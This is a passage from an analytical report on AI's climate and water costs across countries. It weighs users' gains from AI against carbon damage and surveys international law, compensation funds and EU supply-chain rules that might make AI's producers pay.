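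A take-back rule could make a company remove its servers, but it could not restore the river water that evaporated while they ran. The Basel Convention does not require this removal, because the servers arrived as new goods and became waste in the host country. The host country could make removal a condition of the company's permit and require the company to deposit the money for it in advance.

Requiring a government's consent would do little for data workers, because moderators are the ones who have to watch the videos. A more useful version of the rule would give workers a written description of the material before they sign a contract. That would help applicants whom a job advertisement had misled, but not those who had no other offer.

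## Gains from AI set against damage from its emissions

The warming from AI's electricity use affects every country, including those with no AI industry. Aczel and colleagues report that more than 150 countries have no data centres built for AI, and that the United States and China have over 90 per cent of the computing capacity in the 32 countries that have them.

China has far more AI computing than Italy or Japan, although its average income is well below theirs, so it does not fit a division between rich countries that host AI computing and poor countries that don't. For countries with little or no AI computing, rich or poor, the question is whether their people gain more from AI than they lose from its emissions.

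### Profits, taxes and computing capacity

Countries without an AI industry are unlikely to see much of the profit from AI. The companies behind the most widely used AI systems are mostly American or Chinese, and they don't publish their AI profits by country. Aczel and colleagues report that corporate investment in AI exceeded $580 billion in 2025, which suggests that investors expect large profits.

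A country can still tax AI services that its people buy from abroad. Kenya charges 16 per cent value added tax on foreign digital services, so a $20 monthly chatbot subscription should bring its treasury $3.20. A free account brings it no tax. Tax on the company's profit goes to whichever country the company reports that profit in.

Businesses and universities can rent computing capacity from abroad too. Aczel and colleagues say that renting costs more, is slower and gives users little say over how models develop. They add that languages with few speakers attract less investment. A programmer in Zambia who wants to train a model in Bemba therefore loses a lot from the lack of local computing, while a shopkeeper who wants a letter translated into English may lose almost nothing.

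### Who uses AI

The number of data centres a country hosts is only loosely related to how widely its people use AI. The United States has the most data centres but ranks only 21st in the share of working-age people who use AI, at 33.0 per cent. The United Arab Emirates leads with 70.1 per cent, followed by Singapore with 64.3 per cent. These are Microsoft's estimates for the second quarter of 2026, reported in IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026).

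Microsoft (2026) counts anyone who used a generative AI product during the period. It adjusts anonymous data on its own products for differences between countries, such as which devices people use. The series shows steady growth in both richer and poorer countries.

| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap in percentage points | North's rate divided by South's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
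| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

The gap in AI use between richer and poorer countries is widening in percentage points, as Microsoft (2026) reports, but the ratio has barely changed. Use has grown at nearly the same rate in both groups, with poorer countries starting from a lower level.

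A count of users treats someone who asked a chatbot one question the same as a programmer who uses it all day. In September 2025 the American AI company Anthropic compared each country's use of its Claude chatbot with its working-age population. Singapore's use was 4.6 times what would be expected from its working-age population, India's was 0.27 times and Nigeria's 0.2 times. Use per working-age person was about 23 times as high in Singapore as in Nigeria, though other chatbots may be more popular in Nigeria. Later data show Claude use becoming more concentrated. The 20 countries with the highest use per person went from 45 to 48 per cent of population-adjusted use between two of Anthropic's reports, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time*.

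Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* estimates that nearly four billion people lack the electricity, internet access or computing needed to use AI. AI use in Malawi and Laos, whose main languages are poorly represented in AI systems, is lower than their incomes and internet access would predict. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* recommends "small AI", meaning cheap tools for particular tasks and local languages. These would help farmers and clinics sooner than a national effort to build the most advanced models.

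People in poorer countries also use AI for somewhat different purposes. Anthropic (2026) found that work is the most common use of Claude overall, but that coursework is more common in the lowest-income countries than elsewhere, and personal use is more common in rich ones. A student who cannot afford a tutor may gain a lot from a free chatbot, but the gain will not appear in national income for years, if ever. The benefits of cheaper translation and medical advice are similarly hard to measure, so there are no reliable national totals for these gains.

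### What the time saved is worth

*Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution*, an International Monetary Fund working paper by Fan and Nguyen (2026), estimates the value of AI use. Fan and Nguyen used samples of a million Claude conversations, each matched to a type of work, and estimates of how long the task would take with and without AI. They valued the time saved at local wages and scaled the result up to cover other chatbots.

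Helping students with coursework, for example, takes an estimated 2.82 hours without AI and 17.6 minutes with it. The time saved is worth about $7.60 for a teacher who earns $3 an hour and about $76 for one who earns $30.

Fan and Nguyen put the total at $2.7 trillion a year, or 3.4 per cent of the combined national income of the 86 countries in their main sample. Their estimate ranges from $1.6 trillion to $6.1 trillion, depending on how they scale up from Claude to the whole market. China is missing because Anthropic does not operate there.

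The total is probably too high as a measure of extra output. A model estimated the hours saved, and nobody timed real workers. An employee who finishes early may do nothing useful with the spare time. The paper cites a survey of firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and most of the firms reported no measurable effect on productivity or employment.

Fan and Nguyen built an index that is zero when AI use is spread evenly between well-paid and badly paid occupations, and close to 1 when nearly all of it is in the best-paid ones. The United States scores 0.49 and Tanzania 0.98. Professionals make up less than 5 per cent of Tanzania's workers, so the time savings there go almost entirely to a small group. AI use may be spreading more evenly between occupations in some countries, since the index fell in 53 of 110 countries between November 2025 and February 2026, up from 32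 of 108 in the previous three months.

### How economists price a tonne of carbon dioxide

The social cost of carbon, used for the damage side of the comparison, is the estimated money value of the worldwide damage from one more tonne of carbon dioxide. Calculating it involves running a model of the economy and climate twice, the second time with slightly higher emissions. The difference between the two runs is the extra damage in each future year. Economists then convert that damage into today's money and add it up.

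Most of the damage is far in the future, so its present value depends heavily on the discount rate. At 2 per cent a year, $100 of damage in 50 years counts as $37 today, compared with $23 at 3 per cent.

Estimates also depend on how much harm economists expect from each degree of warming. The US Environmental Protection Agency adopted a central value of $190 a tonne in 2023. In *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2*, Rennert, Errickson and colleagues (2022) had also argued for a higher value than in earlier work. *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon* (Barrage and Nordhaus, 2024) gives $66. In *National social cost of carbon*, Hwang and Tol (2025) ran their model with different published assumptions about damage, and the total ranged from $1.10 to $189.20 a tonne.

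Aczel and colleagues estimate that AI's electricity use caused emissions equivalent to about 40 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025. At $190 in damage per tonne, that comes to $7.6 billion. Their estimate leaves out the emissions from making chips and building data centres.

### Dividing the damage among countries

Agarwala and Tol (2026), in *Liabilities for the social cost of carbon*, divide the social cost of carbon among almost all countries. They assume that poorer countries are more vulnerable: if one country has half the income of another, the same warming takes a share of its income that is about 28 per cent larger. But a large economy has more money to lose, and the United States has the largest share of the total cost.

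The table applies their shares to AI's emissions at $190 a tonne. The 2030 figures use Aczel and colleagues' projection of 158 million tonnes, which would do about $30 billion of damage.

| | Share of world damage | Damage from AI in 2025 | Damage from AI in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 19.2% | $1.5 billion | $5.8 billion |
| China | 12.4% | $950 million | $3.7 billion |
| India | 6.0% | $450 million | $1.8 billion |
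| Sub-Saharan Africa | 3.7% | $280 million | $1.1 billion |
| Nigeria | 0.8% | $60 million | $240 million |
| Pakistan | 0.7% | $55 million | $220 million |
| Philippines | 0.6% | $44 million | $170 million |
| Bangladesh | 0.5% | $38 million | $150 million |
| Tanzania | 0.1% | $10 million | $40 million |

About two-thirds of the damage, worth $5.2 billion in 2025, falls outside the two countries that have nearly all the AI computing. Much of that falls on Europe and Japan. Sub-Saharan Africa's share is about 22 cents for each of its 1.3 billion people.

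The 2030 projection assumes that AI's share of data-centre electricity doubles to 40 per cent and that power gets hardly any cleaner. It may understate the damage per tonne, which rises over time. *Large-Scale Carbon Removal Will Create Public Health, Economic, and Climate Trade-Offs* has American damage per tonne growing by about 8 per cent between 2025 and 2030. If worldwide damage per tonne grew as fast, the 2030 total would be about $32 billion.

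Agarwala and Tol also calculated what each country would owe if every country paid for the damage it does to others. A country owes money on balance if its share of emissions is larger than its share of the damage. For current emissions of all kinds, China would owe the most, about $8 billion a year, while the United States would receive about $1 billion. The United States emits a lot, but its share of the damage, measured in dollars, is even larger because its economy is so big.

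The result for the United States is reversed when only AI's emissions are counted. If the United States causes 40 per cent of these emissions, it would owe other countries 21 per cent of the damage, or about $1.6 billion for 2025, because it bears 19 per cent itself. A country with no AI computing causes almost none of the emissions and would be owed compensation for nearly all the damage it suffers from them.

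### How far the estimates could be wrong

Agarwala and Tol's estimates of each country's share of the damage are easier to defend than their estimate of the worldwide total, which works out to less than $2 per tonne of carbon dioxide. They concede that this figure is low, and it is low mainly because they expect countries to become less vulnerable as they grow richer. At that price, AI's emissions in 2025 cost Nigeria only about $600,000, compared with $21 million at $66 a tonne and $60 million at $190.

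The shares are uncertain too, and India's is the most disputed. The first estimates for individual countries, published in 2018, put India's share of the damage at 21 per cent, which would be $1.6 billion for AI in 2025. Agarwala and Tol reject the model behind those estimates because it exaggerates damage in hot countries. In Hwang and Tol's main results, India gains from an extra tonne of carbon dioxide because the benefit to crop growth outweighs the harm. China's share in those results is 46 per cent, or $3.5 billion for AI in 2025.

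The assumption about vulnerability could matter more for the poorest countries than either dispute. If vulnerability falls four times as steeply with income as Agarwala and Tol assume in their main results, damage in Bangladesh rises about 15-fold, from $38 million to nearly $600 million. They treat this as a test of the model, not as the most likely case, but it shows how much the estimate for a poor, low-lying country depends on one uncertain number.

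Agarwala and Tol also accept that giving more weight to poor people's losses would raise the total and shift it decidedly towards poorer countries. But the gains from AI would need the same weighting. If a dollar counts ten times as much in Nigeria as in an average country, Nigeria's $60 million of damage counts as $600 million, and every hour that AI saves a Nigerian worker also counts ten times as much. The weighting would not change whether the average Nigerian gains, but it could change the result when a lawyer in Lagos gains and a farmer loses.

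### Whether users gain more than the damage

Worldwide, the $2.7 trillion gain that Fan and Nguyen estimate is over 350 times the $7.6 billion of climate damage. If the true gain were only a tenth of their lowest estimate, it would still be about 20 times the damage.

Their total mostly reflects use in richer countries, so for a poorer country the gain each user would need is a more informative measure. Nigeria has about 224 million people. If one in twenty of them used AI, each would have to gain about $5.40 a year to outweigh the country's $60 million of damage. At a wage of $2 an hour, that is less than three hours of work saved a year, which using AI for a few office tasks might achieve. The required gain rises to about $21 a year in 2030 if the number of users does not grow.

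Under the harsher assumption about vulnerability, the result for Bangladesh is less clear. If one person in twenty there used AI, each would need to gain about $68 a year to offset the damage. A programmer might gain that much, but somebody who occasionally asks a question on a phone probably wouldn't.

A single use of AI does very little damage. Aczel and colleagues assume that an average text prompt takes 0.42 watt-hours. At that rate, about 29,000 prompts cause a dollar of climate damage worldwide. Generating a long, high-resolution video can take more than 400 watt-hours, about as much as 1,000 prompts. By the same estimate, all of ChatGPT's text prompts cause about 160,000 tonnes of emissions a year, less than 0.5 per cent of AI's total. Either text chat uses only a small share of AI's electricity or the estimate per prompt is too low.

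AI could also reduce emissions elsewhere, for example by helping grid operators use more wind and solar power. The International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* projected that wide use of existing AI tools could cut emissions by about 1.4 billion tonnes in 2035. That is far more than AI is likely to emit, but the agency saw little sign that industries would adopt the tools on that scale without help. Efficiency can also increase consumption. If AI makes lorries cheaper to run, companies may send more goods by road. The emissions from AI's electricity are therefore much better established than the savings.

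### Lost service exports

The climate damage from AI's emissions may be a smaller threat to some poorer countries than the loss of work they now do for foreign customers. The Philippines earns almost $40 billion a year from call centres and other outsourced office work. Its share of the damage from AI's emissions in 2025 was about $44 million. A fall of just over 0.1 per cent in those earnings would cost the country as much.

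How many jobs are at risk depends heavily on how much time AI saves. The data that Fan and Nguyen use suggest that answering a customer's question takes 21 minutes without AI and 3.4 minutes with it. If that were true of a whole call centre and the number of questions stayed the same, 16 people could do the work of 100. But they also cite a study of a real call centre, which found that an AI assistant raised productivity by only 15 per cent. At that rate, the work of 100 people would still need 87.

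The real call centre is better evidence about assistants that help human staff than about systems that answer customers without any staff. An American bank could use such a system to end its contract with a centre in Manila. The bank would keep the saving, and the Philippines would lose the wages and the taxes on them. Some of the workers would find other jobs, so the loss to the country would be smaller than the value of the contract.

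Fan and Nguyen leave out job losses and falling wages, so their estimate cannot show whether a country that exports services gains on balance. Studies of individual workplaces cannot show this either. A researcher would need to compare export earnings and employment in places that relied heavily on tasks AI can do with those in similar places that did not. Choi, Hyun and colleagues made a similar comparison in their study of offshoring to China, using American plants in industries with high and low tariff risk.

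A country such as Burundi sells few office services abroad, so it has little income from them to lose. It also has fewer office workers who could benefit from AI than the Philippines does. The Philippines could gain more than Burundi from using AI and still be worse off overall if it lost income from these exports.

### Why a national gain does not settle the matter

Suppose a country has 100 people. AI saves five office workers $40 each, and the warming it causes costs the other 95 people $1 each. The country gains $200 and loses $95, so it is $105 better off. But the loss to the other 95 is still an externality.

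Tanzania may be close to this case, since nearly all of its measured gain goes to professionals, while most people work in farming, manual jobs and services. The government could in principle tax the professionals and compensate everyone else. Unless it does, a farmer's complaint still stands even if the country as a whole gains.

Many of the people who will bear the damage are also too young to use AI, or not yet born. A tonne emitted in 2025 does damage over many decades, and the estimates add all of it together. The time a lawyer in Dar es Salaam saved in 2025 may not help a family that loses its harvest to drought in 2070. Supporters of AI can reply that faster growth now will leave that family richer and better protected. This is plausible if the gains lead to investment in irrigation or schools, but much less plausible if they stay with a few professionals.

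The lawyer would also still gain if the damage were paid for. By Microsoft's figures, about a billion people now use AI, so a charge of $190 a tonne on AI's emissions would average roughly $7.60 per user a year. Heavy users and companies could pay most of it. Some free services might become slower or carry more advertising, but users would keep nearly all of their gains.

The sums owed to each person would be tiny. Tanzania's $10 million for 2025 comes to about 15 cents a person, and sending each payment would cost more than that. Paying the money into a fund for drought insurance or flood defences would be more practical, if it reached farmers as well as the capital city.

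## Duties between states and compensation for cross-border harm

Tanzania cannot tax a power station in Virginia to pay for drought insurance. If it wants money from the countries whose data centres add to the warming, it has to ask for a gift, negotiate a treaty or rely on a duty that those countries already owe it. The best candidate for such a duty is the no-harm rule, which requires a state to prevent activities under its control from causing significant environmental damage to other states. The rule is part of customary international law, which binds states because they generally follow it and accept that they are legally obliged to.

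### From a smelter to the climate

The rule comes from a dispute over the smelter at Trail. The American farmers had no court that could make a Canadian company pay them, so the two governments took over the dispute. In a 1935 treaty, Canada agreed to pay for whatever damage a tribunal found. In 1938 the tribunal awarded the United States $78,000 for damage to crops and trees, out of claims of about $2 million. It rejected claims for livestock and lost business because the evidence was weak or the link to the fumes was too remote.

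In its second award, in 1941, the tribunal declared that no state may let fumes from its territory injure people or property in another state, if the injury is serious and the evidence "clear and convincing". It also set limits on the smelter's emissions and provided for compensation if damage continued even within those limits. The farmers in country B needed the same arrangement when the filter cost 40.

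The awards bound only Canada and the United States. At a conference in Stockholm in 1972, governments extended the principle to all environmental damage, including damage to areas that belong to no state, but also confirmed each state's right to exploit its own resources. They repeated both points in Rio de Janeiro in 1992. According to Pemmaraju, the Rio Declaration also called on states to assess the effects of risky projects, warn their neighbours and make polluters pay. Neither declaration is binding in itself, but in 1996 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the main court of the United Nations, recognised the basic duty as part of international law.

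The International Law Commission's articles of 2001 set out the preventive steps in more detail, but did not settle who pays if a state takes every reasonable precaution and damage still occurs. The commission had been working on that problem since 1978, and its members disagreed over whether the state or the operator should be liable. In 1992 they set compensation aside to finish the rules on prevention first. Their principles on compensation, completed in 2006, recommend that operators pay without proof of fault and carry insurance to cover claims.

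The UN General Assembly only took note of the two texts, and neither became a treaty. The ICJ has since relied on the 2001 text to explain what care a state must take, but the 2006 principles are still recommendations. International law therefore has much firmer rules on preventing damage than on paying for damage that was nobody's fault.

In a July 2025 advisory opinion, the ICJ held unanimously that states must use all means at their disposal to prevent significant harm to the climate. It rejected some governments' argument that the no-harm rule covers only direct damage from one state to another and so does not apply to climate change. The opinion is not binding, but the customary law and treaties it interprets are. This matters for AI because the United States, which has the most data centres, withdrew from the Paris Agreement in January 2026 but cannot withdraw from customary law in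 the same way.

### What a country would have to prove

A country that wants to use the no-harm rule has to go through five steps:

1. It shows significant environmental harm to another state or to the climate, or a risk of it.
2. It traces the harm to an activity on another state's territory or under that state's control.
3. It shows that the other state failed to act with due diligence.
4. If it wants compensation, it shows that this failure caused its loss.
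5. It asks for a remedy, such as an end to the breach, repairs or money.

States must exercise due diligence, a standard of care that considers their conduct and not only the result. A government that sets sensible limits, inspects factories and fines offenders may have met the standard even if an accident poisons a neighbour's river, while a government with no rules may have breached it before any harm occurs. Earlier judgments seemed to require actual harm for a breach. In Völkerrechtsblog's *The Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change* (2025), the legal scholar Jutta Brunnée explains that the ICJ has now settled the point, and a claimant must prove harm only if it wants compensation.

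The table applies these steps to three costs of AI.

| | Emissions from data centres | Water from a shared river | A mine abroad that supplies chip-makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant harm across a border? | Yes, from all emissions together | Possibly, if the river is small or dry | No, if the damage stays in the host country |
| Which state is responsible? | The one where the emissions occur | The upstream one | No other state |
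| What might it have failed to do? | Limit national emissions | Assess the project and warn its neighbour | Not relevant |
| Can the victim prove causation? | With difficulty | Often, with good flow records | Not relevant |

The claim about the mine fails because the damage stays in the host country, as it did at the sinter plant in Mindanao. If acid from a cobalt mine in Kolwezi reached a neighbouring country by river, the Congolese government would owe that neighbour a duty of care. The chip-maker's home country would still owe nothing under the no-harm rule, because buying metal does not give it control of the mine.

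People in Kolwezi could instead bring a human-rights claim against their own government, as campaigners did over the waste in Abidjan. The ICJ cited the Abidjan ruling in its climate opinion as an example of how courts connect human rights with the environment. But such a claim would again put the responsibility on the host country.

For a shared river, the result depends on the flow. A data centre that evaporates a billion litres of water a year takes about 32 litres a second. Nobody downstream would notice this in a river that carries 100,000 litres a second, but it is more than a tenth of a tributary that shrinks to 300 litres a second in August. The upstream state must also consider the combined effect of all the data centres and farms that use the tributary, even if each takes only a little.

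Even a successful claim may achieve little. In 2010 the ICJ found that Uruguay had failed to inform Argentina properly before approving pulp mills on their shared river. It did not find that the mill in operation had polluted the river unlawfully, so Argentina received a declaration of the breach but no money, and the mill stayed open. In 2018 the court ordered Nicaragua to pay Costa Rica about $379,000 of the $6.7 million it had sought after Nicaraguans dug channels through a Costa Rican wetland.

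### Tying one industry's emissions to one country's loss

A country that wants compensation for climate damage must show that climate change contributed to a particular flood or drought, and how much of the damage another state's wrongful conduct caused. Scientists can often establish the first, but the second is much harder, especially for a single industry.

A flood might do $1 billion of damage, and scientists might attribute a fifth of this, or $200 million, to climate change. People have emitted roughly 2,600 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide since 1850, while AI's electricity use caused about 40 million tonnes of emissions in 2025. If each tonne accounts for an equal share of the $200 million, AI's emissions for that year account for about $3,000. The same emissions will contribute to many other floods, droughts and heatwaves, which is how economists arrive at billions of dollars in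 total, but a claim over any one event would cost far more to bring than it could recover.

Some governments told the ICJ that this problem made it impossible to prove causation, while others wanted the court to presume it. The court accepted neither position and required "a sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between a state's wrongful conduct and the loss. It acknowledged that this link is more tenuous than for local pollution, but noted that scientists can calculate each state's total contribution to emissions. An injured state can therefore bring a claim against one large emitter without suing all the others. If the exact loss is uncertain, a court may in exceptional cases award an overall sum it considers fair.

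The court's reasoning does not single out AI, because it holds that the danger comes from all emissions together and that the wrong is a government's failure to control them, not the emissions themselves. A claim against the United States would therefore have to challenge its climate policy as a whole. The government's treatment of data centres could serve as evidence, for example if it exempted their gas turbines from pollution limits. Compensation would cover only the damage from emissions that proper care would have prevented. If a country emitted 100 million tonnes and proper care would have reduced this to 80 million, only the damage from the extra 20 million would count.

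The opinion may be more useful before a data centre is built. The judges considered it important that states assess the climate effects of "particularly significant" individual projects before they go ahead. A one-gigawatt gas power station running all year emits 3 to 4 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, so developers who plan power stations of that size beside their data centres should expect such an assessment. The assessment could reveal cheaper ways to reduce the project's emissions, and opponents could use it in the country's own courts, though it would not stop the project.

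### Which court could hear the case

According to the climate opinion, states owe all other states a duty to protect the climate. Even a country that has suffered no particular loss can therefore demand that an offender stop, though it cannot seek compensation for itself. This gives every country without an AI industry a possible claim.

However, the ICJ can decide a dispute only if both states accept its authority. Of the two countries that host nearly all AI computing, the United States withdrew its general acceptance in the 1980s, and the People's Republic of China has never given one.

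A claim against China might be easier to bring under the Law of the Sea Convention, which has compulsory procedures for many disputes. In 2024 the convention's tribunal advised that states must protect the sea from greenhouse gas emissions. But when the Philippines used those procedures against China over the South China Sea, China refused to take part and rejected the 2016 award. A small island state could expect the same response to a climate claim.

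### Different standards for richer and poorer countries

The no-harm rule requires more of some states than of others. Under the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities, all states must protect the climate, but how much each must do depends on its past and present emissions and its means. About 58 per cent of the carbon dioxide that people emitted between industrialisation and 2019 was emitted before 1990, and industrialised countries had produced most emissions up to then. The principle resembles the argument for ecological debt, but the ICJ treated it as a guide to how strictly existing duties apply, not as a separate debt.

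The court also said that poor countries have duties as well as rich ones, but that a country has to take more care as it grows richer. It described a middle group of countries that have developed considerably since 1992 and now emit a lot. The judges named none, but China plainly belongs in this group. A government that approves a gas-powered data centre in Virginia should therefore meet a stricter standard than one that approves the same project in Bangladesh, though Bangladesh cannot ignore the emissions altogether.

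Expecting less of poorer states is reasonable for climate change but can be harsh on neighbouring countries. If a poor upstream country lacks the staff to monitor a river, its failure to prevent damage may not count as a breach. The farmers downstream, who may be just as poor, would then have no claim for compensation against it.

### Whether the duties cover harm from AI systems

Some scholars want to extend these duties to harm that AI systems themselves cause. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that states already have a legal obligation to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. Such a disaster would affect countries with no AI industry as much as those with one.

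Druzin and colleagues begin with the precautionary principle, which the Rio Declaration applied to the environment. If a threat is serious or irreversible, scientific uncertainty does not justify delaying sensible protection. They contend that the principle now also covers public health and dangerous technologies. They combine it with the right to life, which requires states to protect people from threats as well as to refrain from killing them. Private companies build most AI, but a state must regulate the companies in its territory. They also cite a 2017 opinion of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which held that a state can be responsible for harm to people abroad that originates in its territory.

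Several of these steps are open to dispute, as Druzin and colleagues acknowledge. Some lawyers confine the precautionary principle to the environment, and others think it allows governments to act but does not oblige them to. Druzin and colleagues would make developers prove their systems are safe, but in the Uruguayan case the ICJ declined to use the principle to reverse the burden of proof. The European Court of Human Rights has sometimes required a "real and immediate" risk to life, which is hard to show when experts disagree about whether a danger exists. In 2024 it refused to hear young Portuguese applicants' climate claims against 32 other countries because the applicants lived outside those countries' jurisdiction.

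Critics of the precautionary principle also object that it can be used to argue against regulation as well as for it. Delaying an AI system that detects cancer could lead to deaths, and UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, has urged states to use AI to protect the right to life.

Courts have already held that states must assess serious environmental risks and share information about them, and the ICJ now treats precaution as part of due diligence. It would be a fairly small step to ask the United States and China to assess catastrophic risks from AI and tell other countries what they find. Requiring states to stop companies from releasing a system until they have proved it safe would need much wider agreement.

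Smaller harms from AI also cross borders. In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, Tran (2026) describes an Australian mayor who considered suing the American company OpenAI after its chatbot, ChatGPT, falsely linked him to a bribery scandal. Tran also imagines a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on a free American model. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, a patient may be able to sue the local company, but the American developer's responsibility is unclear. The patient would gain little from a dispute between governments and would do better with a fund that paid promptly.

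### How oil and nuclear schemes pay victims

Oil tankers have had such a fund since the 1970s. Under the current treaties, the owner of a tanker that causes a spill must pay for the damage up to a limit, even if nobody was careless, and must carry insurance for this. Victims generally cannot sue the crew or the company that chartered the ship. Lawyers call this channelling, because it directs every claim to one identifiable party.

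If the damage exceeds the owner's limit, an international fund pays the rest, up to a combined total of about $280 million for each spill. If a spill does $400 million of damage and the owner's limit is $60 million, the fund adds $220 million and every victim receives 70 per cent of their loss. Some countries have joined a further fund with a higher ceiling.

Companies in member countries pay into the fund if they receive more than 150,000 tonnes of oil by sea in a year, each according to the amount it receives. A refinery in Japan can therefore help pay for damage to a beach in another country, even if it did not cause the damage. This is relevant to the wider complaint about burden-shifting because the buyers of a product pay for damage caused while it is being shipped to them, although the fund does not cover pollution at the oil well.

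Nuclear accidents can cost far more, so governments share the cost. In 1957 the United States combined private insurance for reactor operators with a federal guarantee for larger losses. In much of western Europe, the Paris Convention and a supplementary treaty provide at least €700 million from the operator's insurance, then €500 million from the state, then €300 million from member states together, according to Tran. If an accident did €2 billion of damage and no country had set higher limits, a quarter of the loss would remain unpaid.

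Victims can claim only against the operator, a rule known as channelling, and usually only in the country where the accident happened. They have 30 years to claim for injury, since cancers can take decades to appear, but generally only ten for property damage. During the drafting, Germany and Austria objected that channelling also protects a supplier whose negligence caused the accident. The objection is fair, since a supplier that never has to pay damages has less reason to be careful.

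### What the loss and damage fund has paid

Governments agreed in 2022 to create a fund for poorer countries that suffer climate damage. Rich countries insisted that it should not imply legal liability, so it is not a compensation scheme. Contributions are voluntary (Climate Funds Update, 2026). Countries pledged about $661 million at the climate talks in Dubai in 2023, but only about $144 million more over the next two years.

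The most recent full totals, as of May 2026, come from Loss and Damage Collaboration's *From plans to action* (2026).

| Stage | Amount |
|---|---|
| Pledges from 27 contributors | $822 million |
| Pledges under signed agreements | $592 million |
| Money received | $456 million |

The total pledged is about a ninth of the damage that AI's emissions in 2025 alone may do, assuming $190 of damage per tonne. AI causes only about a thousandth of the world's carbon dioxide emissions.

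By November 2026 the fund had apparently not paid for any projects. Its start-up budget for 2025 and 2026 is $250 million, according to UNFCCC (2025), the body that runs the UN climate treaty. Countries can apply for grants of $5 million to $20 million, and at least half the money is reserved for small island states and the least developed countries, according to a UNFCCC overview. But at the climate talks in Antalya that November, New Zealand still called it premature to give the fund new guidance before its board had approved any requests.

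After floods in Nepal and China in August, the board of the loss and damage fund held an emergency meeting and provisionally set aside another $21.6 million to test faster applications (Hong (2026), *Loss and damage negotiations expose continuing divide over finance*, a report for the advocacy group Third World Network). Developing countries wanted a permanent procedure for rapid payments and a clear call for more money from rich countries, but Hong reports that the final text in Antalya contained neither. The fund's chief executive said in Antalya that it had to move "from being ridiculous to being relevant" (PINA (2026), *Global Loss and Damage Fund Chief assures Pacific of real financial action*).

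The oil fund does not depend on voluntary donations, because its members must make their companies contribute. A similar levy on AI could be small. AI used about 93 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity in 2025, so a charge of 0.9 cents per kilowatt-hour would have raised slightly more in that one year than the loss and damage fund has received in pledges since 2023.

### A shared fund for harm from AI

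Tran considers whether such schemes could pay people whom AI systems harm in other countries. One model is the programme that compensated people in poorer countries for serious side effects of Covid-19 vaccines. Claimants did not have to prove a manufacturer was at fault, and they could claim even where local courts barely worked. Many legal scholars favour the same approach for AI, because victims can rarely find out why a system failed.

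Tran has more doubts about public money. Governments supported vaccines because mass vaccination protected everyone, whereas companies develop most AI for profit. If taxpayers covered the damage, the companies would keep the gains and have less reason to prevent harm. An industry levy would largely avoid this objection.

It is also unclear who should pay. A reactor has one operator, but a medical chatbot may involve an American developer, a cloud provider and a small company in Indonesia. If the law directed every claim to the small company, one serious error could bankrupt it. Tran considers choosing a single responsible party close to infeasible, which seems too pessimistic, at least for financing. Contributions to the oil fund do not depend on which refinery was to blame for a spill, and an AI fund could likewise charge the few companies that do most of the computing, whoever built the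 final product.

Deciding what counts as harm is a harder problem. An oil spill has a date and a place, and a fisherman can show how much income he lost. Tran lists environmental damage, biased decisions and the erosion of local cultures among the harms that AI may cause gradually. A fund could not easily put a price on the decline of a language or decide whose AI was responsible. It could work for narrower groups, such as patients who receive dangerous medical advice, or content moderators, since doctors can diagnose the moderators' illness and employers know what they watched.

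Tran does not propose a particular design, and expects rivalry between the United States and China to make a global agreement difficult. A smaller group of countries could start a fund without them, as the oil fund's members did without the United States. The oil fund can charge the companies that receive oil in its member countries, but an AI fund without the two leading countries would have to charge companies for selling AI services to its members' citizens, much as Kenya taxes foreign digital services.

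### Sharing the gains instead

Other proposals would give poorer countries a share of AI's benefits, whether or not AI has harmed them. In 2020 researchers at Oxford proposed a "windfall clause", under which AI companies would promise in advance to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits, measured as a share of world output. No company's annual profit has come close to 1 per cent of world output, which is more than $1 trillion, so a clause that applied only above that level would have paid nothing so far. However, companies may find it easier to promise money that they do not yet have.

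In 2024, a UN advisory body recommended a more immediate measure, a global fund to help poorer countries obtain computing power, data and training. Environmental law offers a model for financing it. Under a biodiversity decision from the same year, large companies that profit from genetic data should pay 1 per cent of their profits or 0.1 per cent of their revenue into a fund, and at least half of the money should go to indigenous peoples and local communities. At the revenue rate, an AI company with revenue of $100 billion would pay $100 million. But the biodiversity payments are voluntary unless a country makes them compulsory, so they could fall short as the pledges for climate damage did.

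Sharing benefits avoids the hardest legal questions, because nobody has to prove fault or trace a tonne of carbon dioxide to a flood. It could also include a country like Burundi, whose main loss may be that few of its people can use AI. But a company's payment would not depend on the damage it did, so it would give the company no reason to use less water or cleaner power. The benefits might also not reach the people who are harmed. For example, a computing centre in the capital does not provide clean water to a village that has lost its stream to a mine.

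## Duties on companies: supply-chain laws, suits at home and border charges

The no-harm rule does not help villagers whose stream has been polluted by a mine, because the damage stays within one country. A law aimed at companies may help them stop the pollution or get compensation, since a mining company often has owners, customers and assets in countries with stronger courts. French law, for example, can make a company that buys Congolese cobalt check how the mine affects people nearby.

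### What the EU directive requires

The broadest law of this kind is the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/1760* (2024), which requires very large companies to exercise due diligence over their own operations and their suppliers. A company must first use reasonably available information to identify where serious harm is most likely. It must then investigate those areas in depth, try to prevent or end the harm it finds, and set up a way for people to complain. It must also check at least every five years whether its measures are working.

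Several harms on the directive's list occur in AI's supply chain, including pollution that damages people's health, water use that leaves people without safe drinking water, and dangerous working conditions. The list also includes pay too low to live on, for self-employed people as well as employees, which goes further than the ILO's platform convention.

The EU cut the law back before any company had to comply. *Directive (EU) 2026/470* (2026) limits the duties to EU companies with more than 5,000 employees and worldwide revenue above €1.5 billion, up from 1,000 employees and €450 million. Foreign companies must comply if they earn more than €1.5 billion a year in the EU, regardless of how many people they employ. The amendments also dropped the duty to adopt a climate plan. Member states must apply the rules from July 2029.

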